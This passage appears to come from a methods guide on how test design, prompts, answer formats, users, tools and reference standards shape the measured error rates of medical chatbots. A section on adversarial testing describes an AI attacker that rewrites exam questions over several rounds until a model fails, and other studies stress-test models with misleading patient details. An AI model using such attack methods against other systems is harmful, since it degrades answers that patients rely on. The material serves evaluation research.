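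Even after weighting, the vignettes included too many women and too many patients aged 14 to 49. The groups were also fairly coarse, and patients within a group often differed in how urgently they needed care. A chatbot could therefore get a vignette right but be wrong about many of the patients the vignette represents. The researchers accepted these differences because stricter grouping would have produced far more vignettes for doctors to review.

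### Where the cases come from

Most test sets have no such weights, but the source of their cases gives some idea of whether the reported error rate is likely to be higher or lower than the rate for ordinary patients.

| Source of cases | Usual effect on the error rate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Lowers it | The question contains the facts needed to reach a single right answer |
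| Teaching vignettes | Lowers it | The writer knows the diagnosis and includes findings that point to it |
| Published case reports | Either | The diseases are rare, but the authors wrote the text after the diagnosis |
| Specialist referrals | Raises it | Other doctors have already dealt with the easier cases |
| Consecutive patient records | Little, if the records are complete | The cases arrive in their natural proportions |

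Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style benchmarks and 45% to 69% on benchmarks based on clinical practice. The cases probably explain part of this gap, but the scoring differs too. One of the practice-based results, 60% on OpenAI's HealthBench, is the share of available points earned, not the share of cases answered correctly. Gong and colleagues also cite a review of 761 studies of language models in medicine, which found that only 5% used data from real patients.

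Results for a single model are more informative. Sarvari and Al-fagih's *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* describes several earlier studies of GPT-4. In one, the model correctly answered 87.2% of 109 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam but produced a shortlist of diagnoses for only 75% of 63 case reports from journals. In another, its first diagnosis was right in 27 (39%) of 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

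Using case reports can raise or lower a model's error rate. Journals have little reason to publish a report of an ordinary chest infection, so the diseases tend to be rare or the symptoms misleading, which makes the cases harder. But the doctors who write the reports already know the diagnosis, and they tend to describe the findings that turned out to matter and leave out the dead ends. This makes the cases easier, because the model gets a tidier account than any doctor had at the time.

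Evaluators then edit the text again. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) used 392 published reports. One investigator removed the original doctors' assessment and list of possible diagnoses, leaving the history, examination and test results. The researchers then used a small language model to calculate the perplexity of different diagnoses given the remaining text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of each word fragment, so a lower value means a more predictable diagnosis. The median was 39.9 for the true diagnoses and 133.3 for wrong ones that other models had suggested.

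Hindsight in the text would produce this result, but a neutral record would probably produce a similar one, because symptoms are evidence of disease. Hirosawa and colleagues also warn that perplexity depends on how common the words in a diagnosis are and whether they appear in the case description. Their result therefore doesn't settle whether rarity or hindsight has the larger effect. An error rate from case reports could be higher or lower than the rate among ordinary patients.

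When cases come from referrals, the referring doctors have already selected them. NOHARM's questions to specialists, for example, leave out everything that primary care doctors felt able to decide alone. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same problem with scans, where local referral habits narrow the range of patients tested. Referral may still make some errors less common. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. If chatbots follow the same pattern, one tested on hospital patients would miss more emergencies but raise fewer false alarms among people at home, whose illness is often at an earlier stage.

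Consecutive records avoid most of these problems, but contain few of the cases that matter most. If 1% of patients have an emergency, 1,000 consecutive records include about ten emergencies, and missing one raises the under-triage rate by about ten percentage points. Records can also lack information that the doctor had. Another option is to sample patients' own accounts. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* uses cases that researchers drew at random from people's descriptions of their symptoms and left in the original words, to try to match how often each kind of symptom occurs.

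### Same models, different cases

Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, tested 22 models on common and complex cases. Two hospital doctors on the team wrote the 60 common cases, which differed slightly from textbook descriptions. The 104 complex cases came from real patients discussed on a medical education website, and the team rewrote them to make them harder for models to recognise. In both sets, the models received the information in stages.

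At the final stage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate was 0% on the common cases and 16.7% on the complex ones. These figures understate the difference, because the complex cases had an additional stage with advanced tests such as MRI scans and biopsies. With only the history, examination and basic tests, the model's error rate was 0% on the common cases and 44.1% on the complex ones.

If 5% of a clinic's patients resembled the complex cases, re-weighting would give an expected error rate of about 2.2%. But zero errors in 60 common cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6% on such cases, which make up the other 95% of this clinic's patients. The model's overall error rate there could therefore be nearly 8%. To narrow the estimate, researchers would need to test more of the common cases, even though the model made no errors on the first 60.

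*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that can affect several organs. The models first suggested three diagnoses from the patient's history, then gave a final diagnosis after receiving the test results.

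| Model | Wrong final diagnosis, COPD | Wrong final diagnosis, relapsing polychondritis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 of 28 (7%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Kimi K1.5 | 2 of 28 (7%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Doubao 1.5 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 20 of 28 (71%) |

Across the four models, the error rate was 11% for COPD and 49% for relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease. The overall rate was 30% because half of the cases were relapsing polychondritis. If only 1% were, the overall rate would be about 11%.

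The mix of cases also affects which model looks best. Doubao made far fewer errors than Kimi overall, but Kimi would have the lower error rate if fewer than about 6% of patients had the rare disease. That reversal depends on a single COPD case, so it is no reason to prefer Kimi. Still, a clinic that sees almost no rare diseases can learn little from Doubao's large overall lead. The study also can't show that rarity itself caused the errors, because relapsing polychondritis involves more organs than COPD and has less familiar symptoms.

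### A random sample of hospital admissions

Sarvari and Al-fagih drew 1,000 admissions at random from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital, instead of choosing cases by hand, and tested 18 models on them. These patients were very ill, with an average of 14.4 diagnostic codes each. A separate model judged each answer by comparing it with the codes on the patient's bill. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the eight models in the comparison missed between 2.6% and 8.2% of the diagnoses that counted.

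Those rates are surprisingly low for such complicated patients, probably in large part because of which diagnoses were counted. The records contained no medication history, physical examination or heart tracing, so a model could not have inferred some of the diagnoses. Other codes, such as homelessness, were not diagnoses. The judge therefore excluded 59% to 65% of the codes, depending on the model.

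Excluding diagnoses that nobody could infer is reasonable, but here the exclusions depended on the model's answer. If the answer missed a diagnosis, the judge considered whether the model could have inferred it, and excluded it if not. Diagnoses that the answer covered always counted. As a result, Gemini 2.5 had 5,921 diagnoses in its denominator and o4-mini only 5,045. If o4-mini's 4,630 correct diagnoses were divided by Gemini's total, its miss rate would be 22%, not 8%. This comparison is rough because some of Gemini's extra diagnoses may have been lucky guesses, but it shows how exclusions can reintroduce selection after cases are drawn at random.

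The study also did not penalise wrong suggestions. A bill doesn't list every condition a patient has, so the researchers could not tell which extra diagnoses were mistakes. Their figures are miss rates, so a model could still do well if it suggested many diseases the patients didn't have.

### Removing unclear cases and keeping hard ones

Evaluators often remove cases whose right answer is unclear, which makes scoring easier but usually lowers the error rate. Einhauser and colleagues measured this effect in their antibody study by removing the 241 of 856 blood samples with intermediate results on the reference standard and recalculating the accuracy of each test. Sensitivity rose by 2 to almost 10 percentage points. The share of positive samples that one test missed fell from 14.7% to about 5%, and another test no longer missed any.

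Studies of language models make similar exclusions. Wang and colleagues chose cases with a clear primary diagnosis and left out patients whose other illnesses could complicate the diagnosis. Many people with COPD also have heart disease or other conditions that cause breathlessness, so the models' error rate would probably be higher in a real lung clinic than the 11% in the study.

Selecting cases that earlier models failed raises error rates. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, which OpenAI scores against criteria written by doctors. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the 1,000 examples in the HealthBench Hard subset were especially difficult for the leading models of the time. Those models scored below 32% on the subset, according to *Medmarks* (2026). OpenAI has published charts showing the same models' scores on both sets.

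| Model | Full HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% |

Some criteria carry negative points that can cancel out the positive ones, so GPT-4o may have given some useful answers despite scoring zero. But the choice of cases alone lowered every model's score by at least 21 points.

Choosing cases because certain models failed them also makes those models look worse than they are. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each of 1,000 equally difficult cases. It fails about 200, and an evaluator makes these into a "hard" set. On its original answers, the model's error rate on this set is 100%. If it tries the set again, it will fail only about 40 cases, because its chance of failing each one is still 20%. A new model with the same ability would also fail about 40 and would look much better than the old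 one. Real hard sets do contain more difficult cases, but this effect may still account for part of the measured improvement from older to newer models.

A case that one person or system got wrong may not be difficult for another. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker, an online tool that advises patients on how urgently to seek care, on cases reported to authorities because the original triage had been wrong. The tool chose the right urgency in 91% of them. This suggests that the tool could catch some human mistakes, but it doesn't show that the tool is better than the staff, whose error rate on these cases was 100% because the test excluded every patient they had triaged correctly.

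### Cases the model saw in training

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, and this text may include the questions that researchers later use to test them. This problem, usually called contamination, can also be treated as one of case mix, with seen and new cases as two types. If 40% of a test's cases are seen, with a 5% error rate, and the rest are new, with a 20% error rate, the overall rate is 14%. A clinic's patients are all new to the model, so the relevant rate for them is 20%.

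Evaluators seldom know which cases a model saw in training, so they use dates. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases from four online medical communities where verified doctors answer questions, and they add new cases every week. They tested 38 models on the full set and on only the cases posted after each model's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data ends. When a company had not disclosed the cut-off, they used the model's release date. Thirty-two models scored lower on the newer cases, and the largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi-K2.

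The full set also contains the newer cases, so these drops understate the difference between scores on older and newer cases. If half the cases were posted after a model's cut-off, a drop of 4 points from the full set would mean a difference of 8 points between the two halves. Even so, contamination seems unlikely to explain most of the errors on this benchmark. The best model, GPT-5.2, earned only 39.2% of the available points on the full set, which includes any cases it had seen.

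Contamination is only one possible reason for the drop. Models may also do worse on recent cases because medical guidelines have changed since they were trained. To test this, Yan and colleagues ran six models on cases from January 2026, with and without a search of the medical literature. Qwen3-14B scored 15.5% on the full set, 8.7% on the January cases without the search, and 15.5% on the January cases with it. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, 36.8% and 37.2%, respectively.

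Qwen's recovery suggests that it lacked knowledge, since general literature would not normally contain the doctor's answer to a particular patient. But the researchers used the search only on the January cases, and it might have raised scores on older cases just as much. The January cases could also have been harder. Testing a model with a later cut-off on the same cases would help check this, because hard cases should lower its score too.

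Rewording the questions is another way to look for contamination. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 averaged 73.8% on cases from three existing diagnostic sets and 74.3% on versions reworded by an earlier method. If it had merely memorised the wording, its score should have fallen on the reworded versions. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because a model may recognise a familiar case in new words.

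GPT-5's average fell to 67.7% when Zhang and colleagues used their method, DyReMe, to make the cases more misleading. Some patients in these versions had misdiagnosed themselves, while others mentioned irrelevant medical history. The drop shows that such details can mislead the model, which is a separate problem from contamination.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Developers who want to improve a model, and hospitals that want to know what could go wrong, have good reason to test it on deliberately hard cases, which are an efficient way to find failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 500 ordinary conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about two examples, too few to show what they have in common. A set of hard cases may contain dozens. Hard cases also reveal differences between models that perform similarly on easy ones. Wang and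 colleagues found that their four models did not differ significantly in how highly they ranked COPD among their first suggestions, but differed clearly for relapsing polychondritis.

The same sets are unreliable for estimating how often failures occur in use. Zhang and colleagues describe DyReMe as a stress test, and it chooses among four kinds of misleading detail with equal probability, though the four are presumably not equally common among real patients. If misleading details are rarer in practice than in the test, the test will overstate the error rate, even if each case is realistic.

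Selecting cases for low scores can also affect the rate of a particular kind of error in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI reported inaccuracy rates on HealthBench Hard of 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5-thinking. GPT-5-thinking had this low rate even though it earned fewer than half of the available points. An answer can lose points by leaving something out, and cases chosen because models omitted things may not be the ones in which they make false statements. The 1.6% could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary conversations.

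Evaluators could use hard cases to estimate error rates if they recorded how they selected the cases and weighted the results accordingly. HealthBench Hard makes up a fifth of HealthBench, so o3's scores of 59.8% on the full set and 31.6% on the hard subset imply about 67% on the other 4,000 conversations. Readers can't use the same calculation to estimate performance in ordinary use, because the full set was also "selected for difficulty", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. To estimate how often a chatbot fails its users, researchers would also need to know how common each kind of conversation is in ordinary use.

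## Putting the case to the model

The same model could have very different error rates for the same illness, depending on how someone presents the case. A researcher might paste in a full account of a woman with a sudden, severe headache and ask the model to choose one of four levels of care. The woman herself might type "bad headache, could it be stress?" into her phone.

Besides the prompt, settings, tools and answer format, the index test therefore includes the information that the model receives and the person typing.

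### The instruction

Evaluators usually add an instruction to a case, and its details can strongly affect the model's answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on five-option exam questions. An earlier protocol for these exams had included a sample answer to show the required format, and models tended to favour whichever answer the sample contained. The researchers removed the sample and, where they could, restricted the output to permitted answers.

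| Model | Error rate, earlier protocol | Error rate, new protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-70B | 83.2% | 44.2% |
| PLLuM-70B | 60.6% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.1% | 36.9% |
| Bielik-11B | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The questions were the same under both protocols. Meditron's error rate nearly halved, PLLuM overtook Bielik, and the best model's score hardly changed. Because both the instruction and the restriction on output changed, the results don't show how much each contributed.

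An instruction that helps one model can harm another. Evaluators often ask models to reason step by step, but *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports that this lowered the accuracy of medical models by 5.7% compared with asking for the answer directly. The wording of the case can also affect results. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier work in which phrasing changed the performance of clinical models by 8% to 50%, and the order of the information changed it by 5% to 18%.

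Readers can judge the prompt only if the researchers publish it. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies and found full prompts in 41.1% of them and no prompts in 26.0%. Only 16.7% mentioned settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

Some researchers test several wordings and publish all the results. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy for each of five prompt styles, including formal, simplified and role-play. It measures consistency separately, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every style.

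### Choosing from a list or answering freely

A list of options shows the model what the right answer might be. For *AI in respiratory care*, Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions based on the 2025 GOLD report, an international guideline on COPD. Thirty needed a yes or no, 30 offered four options, and 30 were open-ended. The researchers put every question to six AI systems once a day for a week, which produced 3,780 responses. The systems answered 95.6% of the yes/no questions and 92.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 83.2% of their open-ended answers were "high quality".

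The last figure is on a different scale. An open-ended answer counted as high quality only if it followed the guideline completely. Another 15.4% were of moderate quality because they gave the main recommendation but omitted secondary details. Only 1.4% were low quality because they lacked the main recommendation. Each system also received a weighted score, with 1 point for a high-quality answer, 0.7 for a moderate one and 0.3 for a low one.

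| Format | What counts as failure | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Wrong answer | 4.4% |
| Multiple choice | Wrong answer | 7.9% |
| Open-ended | Anything below high quality | 16.8% |
| Open-ended | Points lost on the weighted score | 5.6% |
| Open-ended | Low quality only | 1.4% |

Open-ended questions therefore have either the highest or the lowest error rate of the three formats, depending on how good an answer has to be.

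Guessing also affects the comparison between yes/no and multiple-choice questions. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random from *n* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. On that assumption, the systems answered about 91% of the yes/no questions and 90% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without guessing, so guessing would explain about half of the gap in accuracy.

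The study can't isolate the effect of format, because each format had its own questions. Gemini 3 came last on the closed questions and first on the open-ended ones, but differences between the questions may have caused some of that reversal. Asking the same questions every day for a week adds little information about the cause. A system that gets one question wrong every day loses 3.3 percentage points in that format.

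Isolating the effect of question format requires asking the same questions in different ways. Lasik and colleagues did this with 26,077 of their exam questions. In some, the model had to list every true statement or every right answer instead of choosing a ready-made combination. In others, they replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". On the altered questions, the error rate of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, rose from 22.7% to 53.0%. The increase was 28.5 percentage points on the English exams and 31.0 on the Polish ones.

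The researchers conclude that standard multiple-choice scores don't reliably reflect medical competence. That seems right, but the altered questions are also harder for reasons that have little to do with medicine. A random guess is right one time in five on a five-option question, but one time in 32 when the model has to judge five statements separately and get them all right. The questions with a "None of the answers is correct" option have a different weakness, because that option is always the right one. MediPhi, a small medical model, improved on the altered Polish exams, and the researchers traced this to its tendency to choose that option.

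They also removed all the options from some questions and had another AI model grade the answers. Qwen3.5-122B's error rate on these was 36.9%, lower than on the other altered questions, though the underlying questions were different.

### Why the effect of format depends on the model

Removing the options does not always raise the error rate. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose internal activity researchers can inspect, using 60 triage cases from an earlier replication of the ChatGPT Health study. The text of each case was identical with and without the options, and the multiple-choice version added an instruction to choose one of four letters.

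| Model | Error rate, multiple choice | Error rate, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.0% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.0% | 31.7% |

Free text helped the smallest model and hurt the other two, but Qwen's difference could easily be due to chance, and the larger Gemma model's difference comes from only six cases.

The smaller Gemma model often chose B, a visit to the doctor within a few weeks, when the right answer was C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers tried all 23 other ways of matching the options to the letters, the model's average error rate fell to 30.2%, close to its rate in free text. It had no general preference for the letter B, so the original order seems to have raised its error rate. Reordering made little difference to the other two models. Models outside this study can be more sensitive. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that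 shuffling the options changed 59.1% of predictions and lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points.

To see where the effect arises, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from a model's internal activity. The classifier ranked an emergency above a non-emergency at least 95% of the time in both formats when it used activity from the case text. It did worse with activity from just before the answer, and for Qwen it was no better than chance. Network features that respond to medical content were also inactive just before the model chose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer.

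The evidence for this is suggestive at best. These models process text from left to right, so an instruction that follows the case cannot affect how they represent the case. The signal of urgency weakened about as much before free-text answers, so the weakening alone can't explain the difference between formats. When the researchers altered features linked to the format, at most two of the 60 answers changed.

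Free text also lets a model give conditional answers, which a single letter cannot express. For one patient, the larger Gemma model recommended emergency care if blood pressure was above 180/120, and a clinic visit the same day or within two weeks if it was lower. A clinician judged three of the model's four conditional answers to be appropriate.

### Who supplies the information

Unlike exam questions, patients don't always supply the facts needed for the answer. *MTDiag* (2026) points out that they may be vague, forgetful or unaware of what is relevant. To measure how much this matters, *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records. Fifteen models first made a diagnosis from the whole record. They then received only a brief note about the same patient, whom they could question for up to 20 turns. Another AI model played the patient.

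GPT-4o's error rate rose from 33% with the full record to 68% in conversation. Across the models, accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points. The models uncovered only 10% to 37% of the fields in the record, and often stopped before using all their turns. But asking more questions did not guarantee higher accuracy. Kimi-K2.5 covered just 14% of the fields but had the best accuracy in conversation, 42%. Accuracy also depended on how the simulated patient spoke, differing by 7 to 8 points between patients with the least and the most education when the medical facts were the same.

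Conversation alone need not cause such a drop. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 licensing exam questions into three-round consultations, and accuracy stayed within 6 points of the score on the written questions. This is probably because their simulated patient began with a detailed account of the case, including test results, often in medical language. The models in MedRoundsQA had to discover much more for themselves. A conversation that begins with the whole case is close to a written test, so the patient's opening message is worth checking.

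Zuo and colleagues then gave the simulated patients mistaken beliefs. An AI model chose a plausible wrong answer for each case, and the patient insisted on it throughout, emphasising the symptoms that fitted. The facts that contradicted the belief were still there, but the patient played them down.

| Model | Error rate, ordinary patient | Error rate, patient with a mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
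| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors matched the patient's belief 81% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The conversations still contained enough information for a better diagnosis. When o1-mini, a reasoning model, made the final decision from GPT-3.5 Turbo's transcripts, the error rate fell from 75.0% to 36.3%. When o1-mini was tested alone, its accuracy fell by only about 2 points if patients had mistaken beliefs, so the largest drops in the study may not apply to newer models.

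Zuo and colleagues call their design a stress test and warn that it may overestimate the effect in routine use. Their results can be re-weighted in the same way as a mix of cases. If one patient in ten held a mistaken belief this firmly, GPT-4o's overall error rate would be about 18.6% (0.9 × 17.7% + 0.1 × 26.2%).

### When members of the public do the typing

Real people may behave differently from simulated patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised Oxford study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to choose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions behind the choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly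 internet searches. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Result | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The error rate for naming a condition was therefore about 5% for the models alone and more than 65% for people using them. The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users at naming a condition and about as well at choosing the level of care.

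The transcripts help explain the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their rate with the full scenario, so participants probably left out some of the information the models needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often failed to pick the right conditions from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 per conversation and were correct about a third of the time.

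The models also contributed to the problem. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The figures for conditions may exaggerate the gap, because participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that writes a longer list has more chances to include a relevant one. The participants were acting out a written scenario. Someone with a real headache could describe it without looking anything up and would have more reason to persist, but might also be frightened. The study took place in 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains of newer models will carry over to real users.

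Simulated users were a poor substitute for real participants. When the researchers used an AI model in their place, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, the model's results were unrelated to the participants' results on naming conditions and only weakly related on the level of care. This is a reason for caution about the results of Mohamed and colleagues and of Zuo and colleagues, whose patients were all simulated.

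In the Oxford study, the error rate for the models alone is closer to what a doctor might get by entering a complete case, while the rate with users is more relevant to a health service that plans to offer a chatbot to the public. A study's methods section should show who typed the cases into the model.

### Tools and hidden settings

Models increasingly work with tools such as web search, and these can raise or lower the error rate. The effect depends on the model. In LiveMedBench, a literature search helped Qwen3-14B far more than GPT-5.2. Search can also make a test too easy if the model finds the published case and its diagnosis online.

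The effect of a tool is hard to judge by comparing different models. When the models in the Oxford study were tested alone, Command R+, which searched the internet, named a relevant condition less often than the other two. It might have done even worse without the search. A fair test would run the same model with and without the tool.

Researchers may also switch off tools that ordinary users have. Al-waqeerah and colleagues tested their six systems without web browsing. One of the six, Manus, is an agent that normally carries out tasks by itself, but they gave it single questions in new sessions to make it comparable with the others, so its error rate in that study may differ from the rate its users experience.

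Using the public app rather than the programming interface for developers can also affect the error rate, since an app may add its own instructions and tools. Only a quarter of the radiology studies that Suh and colleagues reviewed reported whether they had used the programming interface.

### Searching for failures

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model fail. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (*Nature Health*, 2026) reported that 94% of correct answers failed under such testing. Pan, Jian and colleagues gave 16 models a set of exam questions and, for each model, sampled 100 that it had answered correctly. An AI attacker then changed each question. It could add a distracting story or more wrong options, or ask which treatment is *not* appropriate. The attacker read the model's replies and kept trying for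 up to five rounds. Even the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions.

The 94% is an estimate of how often a persistent attacker can find some version of a question that the model gets wrong. This rate grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 43% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.57^5). Failures can also come from repeating a question unchanged. A model that gets the question wrong in 5% of runs has a 23% chance of getting it wrong at least once in five runs.

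The choice of questions also affects the failure rates. Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which would often fail on a second try. Each model also had its own 100 questions, and a weaker model's correct answers may have come from easier ones. The failure rates are therefore an imperfect way to rank the models.

Before the attacks, the researchers changed one instruction, from telling the models that only one option was correct to telling them that more than one could be. The median score fell from 86% to 80%, and three models' scores fell by more than 35%. These drops show how sensitive some models are to an instruction, but the new instruction also makes the question harder, because it no longer limits the answer to one option.

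The study also reports high hallucination rates, but these come from 131 prompts selected because they had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time.

Adversarial testing is still useful for finding weaknesses before patients do, but patients don't usually study a chatbot's replies to make it fail. To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, Pan and colleagues would need to know how often patients write messages like the attacker's, and how often the model fails on the first such message. Readers can recognise an adversarial failure rate by checking whether the test allowed several attempts and whether the denominator includes only answers that were originally correct.

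### Trying several prompts and reporting the best

Evaluators often try several prompts on the same cases. Zuo and colleagues tested three prompts meant to protect models from patients' mistaken beliefs. GPT-4o's error rate was 26.2% with the basic prompt and 24.0%, 21.4% and 29.1% with the three others. GPT-4o did best when told to consider all relevant medical aspects, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with a warning about bias. The researchers published every result. If they had published only the best one for each model, readers would have seen lower error rates and couldn't have known how much those rates depended on the prompt.

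The best result is probably also partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on 100 cases, and the true error rate is 20% with each. If the results vary independently, the lowest of the ten measured error rates will average about 14%. With 1,273 cases, it would average about 18%. In practice, the evaluator tests every prompt on the same cases, so the results tend to rise and fall together, which makes the effect smaller. Still, a small study that tries many prompts can report a clear improvement even when no prompt is better than the others.

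Researchers can prevent this by fixing the prompt, the settings and the scoring before testing begins, or by choosing the prompt on one set of cases and measuring the error rate on another. Mohamed and colleagues used separate sets for the AI model that graded their diagnoses. They adjusted its instructions on 100 conversations, froze the instructions, then measured its agreement with doctors on 200 others. The same method works for the model under test.

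A hospital has good reason to look for the best prompt if its staff will use that prompt in practice, since the prompt is then part of the index test. But the error rate has to come from cases that were not used to choose the prompt. A reader can look for a separate tuning set or a preregistered plan, and check which results the plan covers. Bean and colleagues preregistered the design and analysis of their user study, but added the tests of the models alone later.

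## Establishing the right answer

An evaluator needs a right answer to compare with the model's answer. If the model classifies a lump in a woman's breast as cancer, the right answer could come from a laboratory that examined the tissue, a panel of specialists, or the diagnosis code on her hospital bill. These sources may disagree, so the same outputs can produce different error rates.

Many researchers call the right answer the "ground truth". According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), reporting guidance for medical imaging recommends the term "reference standard" instead when the labels can be uncertain. The table ranks seven common reference standards for questions about individual patients, from strongest to weakest.

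| Reference standard | What agreement with it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later-confirmed diagnosis | The model named the disease the patient had | Exists only for patients who had the biopsy, operation or follow-up |
| Independent expert panel | The model agrees with careful specialist judgement | Specialists disagree, so the choice of panel affects the result |
| Single clinician | The model agrees with one doctor | Another doctor might have given a different answer |
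| Billing code | The model named a condition on the bill | Hospitals assign codes to get paid, and a bill may omit conditions |
| Guideline text | The model follows one organisation's current advice | Advice varies by country, changes over time and doesn't fit every patient |
| Exam answer key | The model would do well in the exam | Some keys are wrong or out of date |
| Another model's output | Two models agree | Both may make the same mistake |

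The order can change with the question. If the question is which drug to try first for high blood pressure, a current guideline is a better standard than one doctor's opinion.

Even when diagnoses are confirmed, a model's error rate may not apply to other patients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, gave three models the written scan findings of 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease. All the patients had surgery, so laboratory examination of the tissue could confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed none of the 24 benign lung lesions. But surgeons seldom remove lesions that look harmless, so these probably looked suspicious, and the radiologists got half of them wrong too. The model might do better on benign lesions that doctors monitor instead of removing.

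A later diagnosis also can't show how urgently a patient needed care. A man with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance even if the cause turns out to be indigestion. For triage, the best available standard is usually the judgment of a panel of doctors who see only what was known at the time.

Guidelines make it easy to check where a right answer came from. *GAPS* (2025) generates its scoring criteria automatically from guidelines, arguing that criteria written by individual doctors have no clear link to the evidence. But a guideline that is right in one country may be wrong in another. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 conversations from HealthBench to Japanese practice, for example by replacing American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones. The researchers scored 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain translation, and the results suggest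 that a stable average can hide many wrong verdicts on individual answers. The average score moved by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the researchers simply repeated the grading.

### How a faulty key changes the error rate

Answer keys in many fields contain mistakes. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, contain errors.

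Suppose that a test has two options per question, that the model is truly wrong on 5% of questions, and that the key is wrong on 7%. If the model and the key are both wrong, they must have chosen the same option, so the evaluator counts the model's answer as correct. The evaluator records an error only when exactly one of them is wrong:

apparent error rate = share with model wrong and key right + share with model right and key wrong

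| True error rate | How the mistakes relate | Calculation | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Independent | 0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.07 | 11.3% |
| 5% | Model repeats the mistake on 4 of every 7 wrong keys | 0.01 + 0.03 | 4% |
| 1% | Independent | 0.01 × 0.93 + 0.99 × 0.07 | 7.9% |
| 0% | Model makes no mistakes | 0 + 0.07 | 7% |

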